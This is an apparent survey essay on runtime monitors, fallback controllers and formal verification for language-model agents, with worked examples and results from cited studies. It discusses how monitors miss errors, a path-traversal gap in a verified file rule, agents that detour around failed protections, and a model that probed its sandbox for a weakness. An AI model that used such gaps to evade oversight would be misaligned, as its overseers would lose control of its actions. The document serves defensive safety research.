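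When the software checked code during generation, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, translated 82.0% of the C programs into Rust that compiled. With the same token limit, the rate was 72.3% when the software checked only finished translations and had the model revise them. For TypeScript, where programs also needed explicit type annotations, the rates were 46.0% and 33.3%. Checking during generation used fewer tokens in both tasks. It also saved time with the Rust compiler, but took nearly twice as long with the slower TypeScript tools.

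Zhou and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version on 100 of the C programs:

| Version | Translations that compiled | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85% | 3,580 |
| No error messages during an attempt | 74% | 4,138 |
| Never goes back more than one statement | 79% | 3,623 |
| Starts over at the first error | 70% | 4,417 |

Most of the benefit comes from recovering within an attempt and from telling the model what went wrong. Rewinding more than one statement accounts for 6% of programs. The system fixed failed translations more often when the needed change was on the line the compiler flagged (50% of 12 cases) than when it was elsewhere (30% of 27 cases), though these groups are small.

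Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, rewind an agent's plan instead of its text. Their system keeps a stack of goals with the user's task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Before the agent starts on a goal, and again after a failure or a significant change, a language model judges whether the goal still serves the task and whether the agent can achieve it yet. If the goal no longer serves the task, the system returns to the parent goal. If something is missing, it adds the missing step as a new goal on top. When a goal has failed twice in a row, the language model also diagnoses the cause:

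| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Add it as a new goal |
| The plan divides the task wrongly | Return to the parent goal |
| The failure is temporary | Retry, up to eight times |
| This path can't make progress | Mark it as failed and return to the parent goal |

In one test, the agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app, and its first call failed because it hadn't logged in. The system added logging in as a new goal, and the agent then completed the task. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, kept making unauthorised calls and badly formed login attempts until it ran out of steps.

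The next table gives the share of tasks completed on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

| Benchmark and model | ReAct | Full system | Without checks on goals | Without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
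| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 41.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4o | 50.7% | 57.4% | 53.1% | 48.3% |
| ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.8% | 71.6% | 62.6% | 69.2% |

The full system did best in every row, but its advantage varied widely. For GPT-4o on AppWorld, it was six tasks out of 417, which could easily be chance. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 on AppWorld, removing either part made the agent do worse than plain ReAct, so a goal stack can do harm if the agent manages it badly. Removing diagnosis also removed the limit on retries, so that column doesn't isolate the value of knowing the cause. On the harder part of AppWorld, the full system roughly doubled the tokens Qwen3.5-9B used per task but used fewer per task solved.

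Most of the system's recoveries didn't go back to an earlier goal. Depending on the model and the AppWorld test set, it added a missing step in 34% to 94% of runs and returned to a parent goal in 4% to 27%. Liu and colleagues say that backtracking changes only the plan. The agent doesn't undo completed actions, and it makes its new plan from the current situation. If a refund has gone to the wrong card, the agent can return to the goal of helping the customer, but this doesn't recover the money. The same model that runs the agent also makes the judgments, so they are much less dependable than a compiler's.

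### What repeated attempts select for

A rejected attempt gets another chance, while an accepted one ends the run. Every retry therefore gives the monitor another opportunity to accept a wrong answer. To see how much this matters, let $w$ be the share of attempts that are wrong, $m$ the probability that the monitor misses a wrong answer, and $q$ the probability that it flags a right one. If attempts are independent, the monitor rejects each with probability

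$$r = w(1-m) + (1-w)q,$$

and the probability that a run of at most $n$ attempts ends with a wrong answer is

$$P_{\text{wrong}} = wm\,(1 + r + \dots + r^{n-1}) = wm\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

Suppose 99% of attempts at a hard task are wrong, and a monitor misses 5% of wrong answers and flags 2% of right ones. A run that halts at the first alarm returns a wrong answer with probability $0.99 \times 0.05$, or about 5%. The monitor flags each attempt with probability $r = 0.9407$, so allowing up to five retries, or six attempts in total, raises the probability of returning a wrong answer to about 26%. The next table shows results for the same monitor on easier tasks.

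| Attempts that are wrong | Wrong answer returned: one attempt | Wrong answer returned: six attempts | Right answer returned: one attempt | Right answer returned: six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 49.0% | 93.9% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 1.0% | 5.1% |

On the easy task, retries are almost entirely beneficial, because the first attempt usually succeeds and a false alarm only leads to another try. On the hard task, nearly every attempt is wrong, so the monitor has up to six chances to miss an error and few right answers to accept. Retrying replaces many refusals with answers, but about 83% of the returned answers are wrong whether the system makes one attempt or six.

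A user who knows that the monitor catches 95% of errors might still trust those answers. Adding a second monitor with the same error rates, and requiring both to approve, would cut the 26% to about 1.4% if the two monitors made mistakes independently. Monitors built on similar models would probably miss many of the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The attempts are also probably not independent. Zhou and colleagues had the model write between 1 and 32 separate translations of each JavaScript program. The share of programs with at least one acceptable translation was 7.0% regardless of how many it wrote. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model kept repeating the same inadequate structure. A monitor will usually catch a repeated error again,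 so repeats don't raise the risk as much as the formula predicts. Feedback can lower the risk by leading the model to a right answer, or raise it by leading the model to a wrong answer that the monitor misses.

The Rust translations show that a program can pass a check and still be wrong. The compiler checks types and memory safety, but it doesn't check whether the new program does the same thing as the old one. Tests that compared the two programs' outputs found full functional success in 8.3% of cases with checking during generation and 9.3% without it, a difference well within chance. Checking during generation raised the share of programs that compiled by about ten percentage points, with no sign of any increase in the share that worked. Zhou and colleagues report this result and note that their system received no information about behaviour during translation.

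### The 4/δ bound

If a system keeps retrying until a verifier accepts, an operator will want to know how long that takes. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for a model that works with a formal verifier. The work passes through four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the result with a solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and a failure repeats the same stage. The expected number of attempts at one stage is $1/\delta$, so for all four stages

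$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

The derivation is correct, but $4/\delta$ is the average number of attempts in a run, not an upper limit. With $\delta = 0.5$, a run takes eight attempts on average, and about 36% of runs need more. Another passage in the paper gives the average as $(4-3\delta)/\delta$, which can't be right because it gives one attempt for four stages when every attempt succeeds ($\delta = 1$).

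The paper's bound on very long runs also fails. Under this bound, the probability of needing more than $k$ attempts is at most a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$. At $\delta = 0.5$, the constant is no more than 8 under the usual definitions, so at most 0.012% of runs should need more than 16 attempts. The true figure for this chain is 1.06%. The probability falls roughly exponentially, but with an extra factor that grows with $k$, because a run's failures can be spread across four stages. The exact distribution is easy to compute and is a better basis for setting a timeout.

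The abstract describes an "extensive empirical campaign" of more than 90,000 trials in which every run reached verification. The trials used no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of $\delta$, a program drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the geometric distribution that the theorem assumes and added up each set. The whole simulation took about 0.1 seconds of processor time. The averages matched $4/\delta$ because the simulation used the same assumptions as the proof. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real language models remain future work.

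Those assumptions are strong. One is that $\delta$ is the same at every stage and on every attempt. The paper takes its example values, from 0.36 to 0.88, from published success rates, which are averages over many problems. Suppose half of all problems have $\delta = 0.9$ and half have $\delta = 0.1$. The average of 0.5 gives a mean of eight attempts, but the true mean is about 22, because the hard problems take 40 attempts each on average. If $\delta$ is zero for even one problem, the mean is infinite. The TypeScript results suggest that problems with $\delta$ at or very near zero are common.

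The chain also never moves backwards, so the system can't go back and rewrite the code after a proof fails. Fixing the Rust ownership error or a plan that divides a task wrongly requires returning to an earlier stage. Dantas and colleagues propose monitoring the success rate during use and resetting the context or adjusting the temperature when it drops. Monitoring could detect a falling $\delta$, but the formula would still leave out the work of redoing earlier stages.

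By the theorem, any $\delta$ above zero leads to the "Verified" state with probability one. Reaching that state means that the program meets its formal specification if the verifier is sound, but a monitor that makes mistakes guarantees only that it will eventually accept something. On the hard task above, unlimited retries would always produce an accepted answer, which would be wrong about 83% of the time.

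## Switching to a fallback policy

A *fallback policy* is a separate, more cautious controller that takes over when the main model's next step looks unsafe. If a car is heading for a wall, for example, another controller has to brake, because halting or rewinding the software won't stop the car. The fallback only helps if it takes over while the harm is still avoidable, so much of the theory is about when to switch.

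### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha published the standard design, the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. It has an unverified advanced controller, a verified simple controller, and a switch that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. Verified code around it lets it move items but not add, delete or alter them, then checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program runs out of time, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could take that program's place.

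People can fully check an answer that is a list, but they may be unable to tell whether a single command to an aircraft is correct. Sha's switch therefore allows a command if the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft from the resulting state. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one that uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one can stabilise it.

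The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe make up its *recoverable region*, which Yang, Islam and colleagues find with barrier certificates. The switch may let an action $a$ through in state $x$ only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,a) \subseteq \mathcal{R},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the recoverable region and $\mathrm{Reach}(x,a)$ contains every state the system could pass through before the switch can act again.

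The same car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second. It needs 25 metres to brake, so it is still in the recoverable region. If the switch acts every half second and the advanced controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, then half a second later the car would be 19.75 metres from the wall and would need about 27.6 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at about 11 metres per second. The switch therefore has to hand over to the fallback policy at 30 metres, while the car can still stop in time.

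The safe controller needs only a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For example, a fallback that brakes a car doesn't also have to get the passenger to the destination. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the advanced controller must not corrupt the safe controller or the switch, the safe controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults the designers considered.

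### When the switch comes too late

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove when a fallback preserves an invariant. Let $J$ be an inductive invariant of a verified model, and let $\mathrm{ctrl}(x)$ be the actions that the model permits in state $x$. Then

$$J(x) \wedge u \in \mathrm{ctrl}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; J(x')$$

for every state $x'$ that the modelled process can reach from $x$ under the action $u$. If the advanced controller picks an action outside $\mathrm{ctrl}(x)$, the fallback has to substitute a permitted one before the action takes effect. $J$ then survives, because the original proof covers the substituted step. The shop's enforcement layer can meet this condition by replacing a refund to the wrong card with `escalate(1182)`.

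Some violations can be detected only through their effects. A controller may brake correctly on a road that turns out to be icy, and the monitor cannot detect the problem until the next measurement shows the car slowing less than the model allows. Mitsch and Platzer prove that $J$ would still hold in such a case if the fallback had acted at the start of the interval in which the violation occurred. But the monitor receives the measurement at the end of that interval, so the theorem establishes when the fallback must act without guaranteeing that it acts in time.

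For physical systems, they also reject monitors that act only after the forbidden event occurs, such as coming within a foot of another car, because a collision may be inevitable by then.

Measurement error can delay the switch further. In one of their examples, the model assumes that another aircraft's speed is constant, and the speed is measured with an error of up to 0.1 units. A monitor that compares only successive measurements accepts any change of up to 0.2. Over nine steps, their bound for this monitor allows the true speed to change by up to 2 units without an alarm. A monitor that carries bounds forward from all earlier measurements detects the gradual change.

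*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) observes that existing methods for designing backup controllers ignore the deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory. A proof can also rest on a model that makes recovery too easy. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a car controller that never brakes and still passes verification, because the modelled obstacles always move out of the car's way. The model has to assume something about obstacles, since no controller can avoid one that appears directly in front of the car.

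### The safety value function

The recoverable region depends on which fallback the designer chose. One can also ask from which states *any* policy could avoid failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance to failure in state $s$, negative once failure has happened. The *safety value function* is the best achievable worst case:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. The minimum picks out the closest the run ever comes to failure, and the maximum picks the policy that keeps this closest approach as far away as possible. For the car, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall and the best policy is to brake at once, so $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. This is the function that made the car's safe set forward invariant.

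The closest approach happens either now or later. If $s'$ is the state that follows from action $a$, then

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a Q(s,a)\big\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = V(s').$$

The guard's monitor raises an alarm when $Q(s,a)$ is negative, because failure is unavoidable after that action. The guard then takes the action with the highest $Q$ instead. Whenever $V(s) \ge 0$, at least one action has $Q(s,a) \ge 0$, so the guard can always keep $V$ non-negative, and the condition $V \ge 0$ passes the inductive test. The states that satisfy this condition form the largest set the guard can keep safe, because every state outside it leads to failure under every policy. A hand-designed barrier function may exclude some recoverable states.

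Suppose an agent has £100 to spend on a phone over three steps. It can buy one outright for £90, or sign a contract that costs £20 now and £45 at each of the next two steps, with an £85 fee for leaving at the second step. The margin $\ell$ is £100 minus the money spent so far.

| Course of action | Total spent after each step | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and keep the contract | £20, £65, £110 | −£10 |
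| Sign, then leave at step 2 | £20, £105, £105 | −£5 |
| Buy outright | £90, £90, £90 | £10 |
| Buy nothing | £0, £0, £0 | £100 |

Signing leaves the agent with £80, far more than buying outright does. But the agent will then overspend by at least £5, so $Q(\text{sign}) = -5$. A monitor that compares spending with the budget would allow the first two payments and flag the third, when the money is already committed. Both choices break the budget even at step 2, so the guard has to act before the agent signs.

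If the agent proposes the contract, the guard replaces it with the action with the highest $Q$, which is to buy nothing. This stays within the budget but leaves the customer without a phone. If the agent proposes the £90 phone, the guard lets it through because its $Q$ is 10. The fallback maximizes only the margin, so it should act as rarely as possible, or its objective should include the task.

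### ReGuard

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for most language-model tasks, but a program can estimate it from simulated runs. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this with a guard called ReGuard, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. Training makes the model's score for each possible next token an estimate of $Q$. The simulator supplies the margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the training signal comes from the action's outcome and not from a label on the text. The trained guard can supervise other agents without access to their weights.

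Standard reinforcement learning may not converge on the equation above, so they train on a discounted version:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\}.$$

Discounting makes $Q$ more optimistic, because it gives some weight to the present margin even when later failure is certain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the phone contract would score $0.1 \times 80 + 0.9 \times (-5) = 3.5$ and pass. With ReGuard's value of 0.99, it scores $-4.15$, and the guard blocks it.

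In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The training objective for this test also rewards reaching the far side. The table shows results when each system makes every steering decision. The privileged controller receives the car's exact position instead of a text description, and serves as an upper bound.

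| System | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged controller | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on the privileged controller's labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the upper bound. The privileged controller's failures presumably began in positions where no steering could have helped. The GPT models had no training for the task, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

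ReGuard has a more serious weakness as a monitor, because it approves many of the actions from which it cannot recover. Pandya and colleagues tested its verdicts by allowing each proposed action and then letting ReGuard try to recover. It had labeled the action safe in 99% of the cases where recovery succeeded, but also in 44% of the cases where recovery failed. They conclude that ReGuard overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. Discounting also contributes to this overestimate, though probably only slightly at a discount factor of 0.99.

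For a Simplex switch, the estimated region should lie inside the true one, so this error is in the wrong direction. A simple remedy is to switch when $Q$ falls below some positive threshold, though this causes more interventions.

In a second driving test, each guard supervised other language models and stepped in only after an alarm. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing safety filter. They trained the classifier to predict whether the next step would cause a crash, and its only response was to end the simulation. It had the fewest failures because the simulation ended before the crash happened, whereas a real car would have kept moving. It brought no more cars to the goal than the unguarded models did, because a run that ended early could not get there. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model it supervised.

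They then gave the stop-only classifier a proper fallback, the model trained on the privileged controller's labels, which had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it steered throughout. The success rate still didn't improve much, because the classifier raised its alarm only when the next step would crash the car, and by then even good steering couldn't avoid the obstacle. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the study that a good fallback helps little without an early alarm.

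The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. ReGuard had to bring each cart under $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. It succeeded with seven carts, compared with five for the untrained model of the same size. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already have near-optimal recovery strategies for tasks that are common on the web.

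In fact, this task hardly needs a learned guard. Removing the most expensive items first gives the lowest possible total, so with $k$ removals left,

$$V = 50 - (\text{cart total} - \text{prices of the } k \text{ most expensive items}).$$

A few lines of code could compute this exactly, provided the prices stay fixed and every removal works.

In the third setting, the guard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The guard received the correct steering action and had to write a sentence persuading the driver to take it. Success rose from 44.9% for the driver alone to 64.2% with advice, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver that responded only to urgent warnings. These figures measure persuasion more than foresight, because the guard didn't have to work out the right action.

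Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Their equation takes the worst case over the moments of a run, but when an outcome is random, it averages the values of the possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to −20 averages 7, so it could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of unavoidable failure.

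### Looking ahead in hidden states

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the text a model is about to write. Its method, BRT-Align, estimates a *backward reachable tube*, the set of states that lead to failure within a given time. The state is the latest token's hidden vector at layer 20. Failure means that a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets gives the text at least a 50% probability of being offensive.

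Their value function leaves out the maximum over policies:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\ \ell(z_\tau).$$

$V$ predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes. Recovery can still be possible when $V$ is negative, and the method depends on this. When $V$ falls to a threshold, the software tries small random changes to the hidden vector and keeps the one that gives the highest $V$.

Karnik and Bansal report that the version trained with the recursive equation warns an average of 7 to 10 tokens before a harmful completion. In one example, it flagged a football story several words before one character insulted another. On Llama-2-7B, it flagged 98.5% of unsafe responses but also 25.0% of safe ones. On one test dataset, about 14% of that model's responses were unsafe, and at that rate about six in ten alarms would be false. A simpler version, trained only on how each response ended, flagged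 96.0% of unsafe responses and 16.0% of safe ones, but its warnings came later.

The table shows how often steering produced an inoffensive response to prompts that otherwise led to an offensive one. SaP is the polytope method that BarrierSteer also used as a baseline. RE-Control learns a value function too, and follows its gradient to change the hidden state.

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
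|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

BRT-Align was also faster than both baselines on every model. But the classifier that defined failure in training also scored the results, and it measures offensiveness, so polite instructions for something dangerous might pass. The responses became less related to their prompts, too. One steered reply, which asked how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm", was inoffensive but would make a poor fallback.

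The theory also has a gap because a single token's vector leaves out most of the context, and two texts with the same vector can continue differently. BRT-Align has no separate trusted controller, because the same model writes the rest of the response after the correction.

### What could take over from a language model

Blocking an agent and leaving it to recover often fails. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that in nearly 85% of interventions the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. An agent that does find a way forward may choose an unsafe one. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines cases where a protection service fails and the agent's ordinary recovery skips the protection, even with no attacker involved. For example, if the shop's identity check is down, the agent might look for another tool that moves money without checking identity.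 A fallback has to satisfy the same invariants as the agent it replaces.

Robots have a better starting point than language models. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes an ordered list of fallbacks: brake, reverse to the last state that had a safe action, search more widely for a plan, and ask a human to take control. Engineers verify braking in advance, so it is available throughout the robot's normal operating conditions.

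The nearest equivalent for a language model is a fixed script. The shop's script could call `escalate(1182)` and tell the customer that a person will reply. Escalating issues no refund, so it preserves the refund rule from every state in which the rule holds. The script's proved recoverable region for that rule is therefore the whole safe set. The proof doesn't cover the shop's other concerns. If the agent has cancelled an order without refunding it, or has told a customer to throw away a faulty heater that turns out to be the wrong model, the script doesn't undo the damage.

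A smaller model can respond to such details and may be easier to test. But it also samples from a softmax, so any rule about its text fails the step condition, as with the larger model. It also needs a record of what has happened so far. If that record is the agent's transcript, a planted instruction or false statement in it can cause errors in the smaller model too, which breaks Sha's requirement that faults in the advanced component can't corrupt the simple one. The payment records alone may not include what the agent promised.

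A human can judge an unfamiliar situation better than either, but may not be available in time. A human fallback therefore usually needs a script to keep the situation safe until the human arrives. People also make mistakes, and Sha's example of a component that nobody can verify is a hospital patient who controls a painkiller pump. The pump has to remain safe whatever button the patient presses.

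A system that switches to a fallback policy also needs a way to decide when to return control to the agent. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot's fallback returns control once the main policy proposes actions with acceptably low risk and uncertainty. A language-model agent whose context hasn't changed may repeat the proposal that triggered the fallback, such as a refund, so the handover should add to the context what the fallback did and why.

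None of these fallbacks has a proved recoverable region for open-ended reasoning, because such a proof needs three things that the braking car has. The first is a model of what happens next. We can predict from physics where a car will be in half a second, but we have no equation that predicts a customer's reply or what the agent will build on a false premise. The second is a margin, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between misleading advice and good advice. The third is a fallback that reliably solves the essential part of the problem. Ordinary programs can do this for sorting and mazes, but no known program always gives the right advice on whether to sue a landlord.

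Researchers who borrow the design for language models mostly acknowledge this. *ADMITBench* (2026) separates a model's industrial advice from an independent evaluator, but does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified switching system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting the design to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents' failures come from probabilistic reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors.

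The shop can still make a simple fallback work from more states by queuing refunds and by handling cancellation and refund with a single tool. It should also count how often the fallback takes over, because each takeover leaves a customer waiting for a person.

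## Proving the enforcement layer correct

The enforcement layer is ordinary software, and engineers have proved properties of such software for decades, though nobody has a proved fallback for open-ended advice. The usual strategy is to assume the language model can output anything and prove that the layer still blocks every forbidden action.

### Allowing every possible output

The earlier proof of the refund rule assumed that the layer compares the cards and pays in one step. Suppose the shop queues its refunds instead. Let $Q(s)$ be the list of refunds waiting in state $s$, and let $R(s)$ be the refunds already issued, as before.

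| Event | What the layer does |
|---|---|
| The model proposes `refund(o,c,a)` and $c = \mathrm{paid}(o)$ | Adds $(o,c,a)$ to $Q$ |
| The model proposes a refund to any other card | Rejects it |
| The model proposes any other action | Leaves $Q$ and $R$ unchanged |
| A payment falls due | Pays the first entry in $Q$ and moves it to $R$ |

The refund rule is true of this layer, but it fails the step condition. If $R$ is empty and $Q$ contains a refund on order 1182 to card 9052, the rule holds, and the next payment breaks it. The proof therefore needs a stronger invariant that covers both lists:

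$$J(s):\quad c = \mathrm{paid}(o)\ \text{ for every } (o,c,a) \in R(s) \cup Q(s).$$

Both lists start empty, so $J$ holds initially. If $J$ holds in some state, it also holds in the next, whatever the model proposes. The layer adds an entry to $Q$ only after the cards have matched. A rejected refund or an unrelated action adds nothing, and a payment only moves an entry that $J$ already covers. By induction, $J$ holds in every reachable state.

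These four cases replace an argument about $10^{4699}$ contexts. In program verification, this treatment is called *havoc*. A variable gets an arbitrary value, and the proof must hold for every possible value. The proof also holds under random sampling, because each run produces one sequence of actions and the proof covers every sequence.

The proof assumes that $\mathrm{paid}(o)$ never changes. If staff can correct a payment record, the correction is a fifth kind of step, and it can violate $J$. The layer would then have to compare the cards again before paying, and the rule would have to refer to the record as it stands at the time of payment.

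Havoc also allows for a model that never calls `refund`, so the method can't prove that customers get their money, or any other liveness property that requires the model to act.

### Containment verification

An agent framework is the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied havoc to PocketFlow, a very small framework. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. Their version accepts only values of type `Action`, which has four variants. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

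The proof is in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against stated conditions. It declares the model as a method with a return type and no body, so the proof must hold for every `Action` the model could return.

Two descriptions of the framework are involved. An abstract model defines which external effects, or *boundary events*, may happen, and a concrete model describes how the software operates. Let $s_M$ and $s_I$ be matching states of the two. Whenever an action $a$ takes the concrete model from $s_I$ to $s_I'$ and produces an event $e_I$, the abstract model must have a step

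$$s_M \xrightarrow{\;a\,/\,e_M\;} s_M'$$

where $s_M'$ matches $s_I'$ and $e_M$ matches $e_I$. The starting states must match as well. Moon and Varshney prove by induction that if the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and matching steps carry the policy over, then the concrete model obeys its own.

The shop's abstract model could leave out the queue. Adding a refund to $Q$ would match an abstract step in which nothing happens, and paying it would match an abstract refund to the right card. A concrete state and an abstract state would match only if every entry in $Q$ names the right card, so the strengthened invariant $J$ would be part of the definition of matching.

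Language models did most of the verification work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the source code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, in four runs on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. That is little effort for a kind of proof that has usually taken much skilled labour, but nobody has yet tried the pipeline on a framework with dozens of action types.

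A model that can see the code may write a specification that just describes what the code does. Moon and Varshney therefore compared runs in which the model wrote the safety property with and without seeing the code. The document agent has a list of documents it may read, but the template for the property mentioned only a list of approved tools. Without the code, the model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the proof covered the restriction on documents but labelled it a restriction on tools. With the code, the model recognised that the agent had no list of approved tools and left the record of tool calls empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because no calls were recorded, and it didn't restrict which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted both versions, as did the pipeline's automatic tests for empty or undemanding specifications.

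The file rule may also have a gap. The published theorem requires each recorded path to pass a test called `StartsWith`, with the workspace folder as the prefix. If the test only compares text, `/work/../private/keys` passes when the folder is `/work`, even though `..` leads back out of it. Other code would have to resolve such paths before the check.

Dafny compiles the verified program to Python. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. The theorem applies to the concrete model, which leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware.

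The method does not cover truthfulness or non-deception, because checking them means interpreting what the model writes. It also gives little protection if a framework includes a general command line among the agent's tools, since permitting that single action permits almost anything the computer can do.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. The theorem does cover every sequence of actions, whichever model chose it, but it assumes that every external effect goes through the typed interface. A more capable model is better at finding a way around that interface. OpenAI's long-running internal model, for example, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. Moon and Varshney recommend running a sandbox underneath the verified layer to limit the damage if a model bypasses the interface.

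### Certificates for single actions

Proof-carrying designs attach to each result a proof that a small trusted program can check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to do this for an agent's actions. The certificate for each action contains proofs of its precondition, which must hold before the action runs, and its postcondition, which must hold afterwards. A certificate for a whole run also contains a proof that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended.

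For a refund, the precondition would be $c = \mathrm{paid}(o)$, and the postcondition would be that $R$ has gained exactly this entry. Only the precondition can prevent harm, because nobody can check the postcondition until the money has been sent.

Lean lets an author write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof of any statement. Koomullil therefore also requires the checker to list every assumption a certificate depends on and reject any that the author hasn't declared. Some declared assumptions are theorems that Lean's library lacks in the right form, and others are standard assumptions of cryptography. The rest are judgments by people or learned models, which no later proof can replace. Of 46 checked results, 17, including the theorem about sequences of actions, need no assumptions of any kind.

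That theorem still depends on people choosing the right conditions. Koomullil tested the checker with a GPT-5 agent that had nine file-handling tools. Koomullil meant to mislead the agent with planted instructions, but it refused more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into its runs. The checker blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target Koomullil had set in advance. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%.

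The six actions that got through violated no declared condition. Five were the first deletions in a sequence of six. The limit was five, so the checker blocked only the sixth. The other action moved a recently changed file, which the conditions for that task didn't cover. The theorem held throughout, and the misses came from the choice of conditions and from how the test counted misses. The checker also let through all six legitimate destructive actions, but six are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

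Koomullil's certificates for text rely more on learned judgments. One releases an answer only if the retrieved sources contradict less than a set share of its claims. A Lean proof shows that this gate applies the threshold correctly, but a learned model decides whether a source contradicts a claim. In a test with planted contradictions, the gate caught all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%.

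### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove a smaller part of the layer: the function that decides whether to allow an action. A language model writes this function in Python from a request in ordinary language, and writes formal constraints on its inputs and result. It then generates unit tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

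$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if the inputs satisfy $C_{\text{pre}}$, the function $p$ finishes and its result satisfies $C_{\text{post}}$. The proofs that interwhen generates for its verifiers are similar.

During a run, another call to a language model reads the agent's inputs, outputs and context and fills in the function's arguments. As with interwhen, a false statement about the original payment could therefore cause the model to pass the wrong card to a provably correct check.

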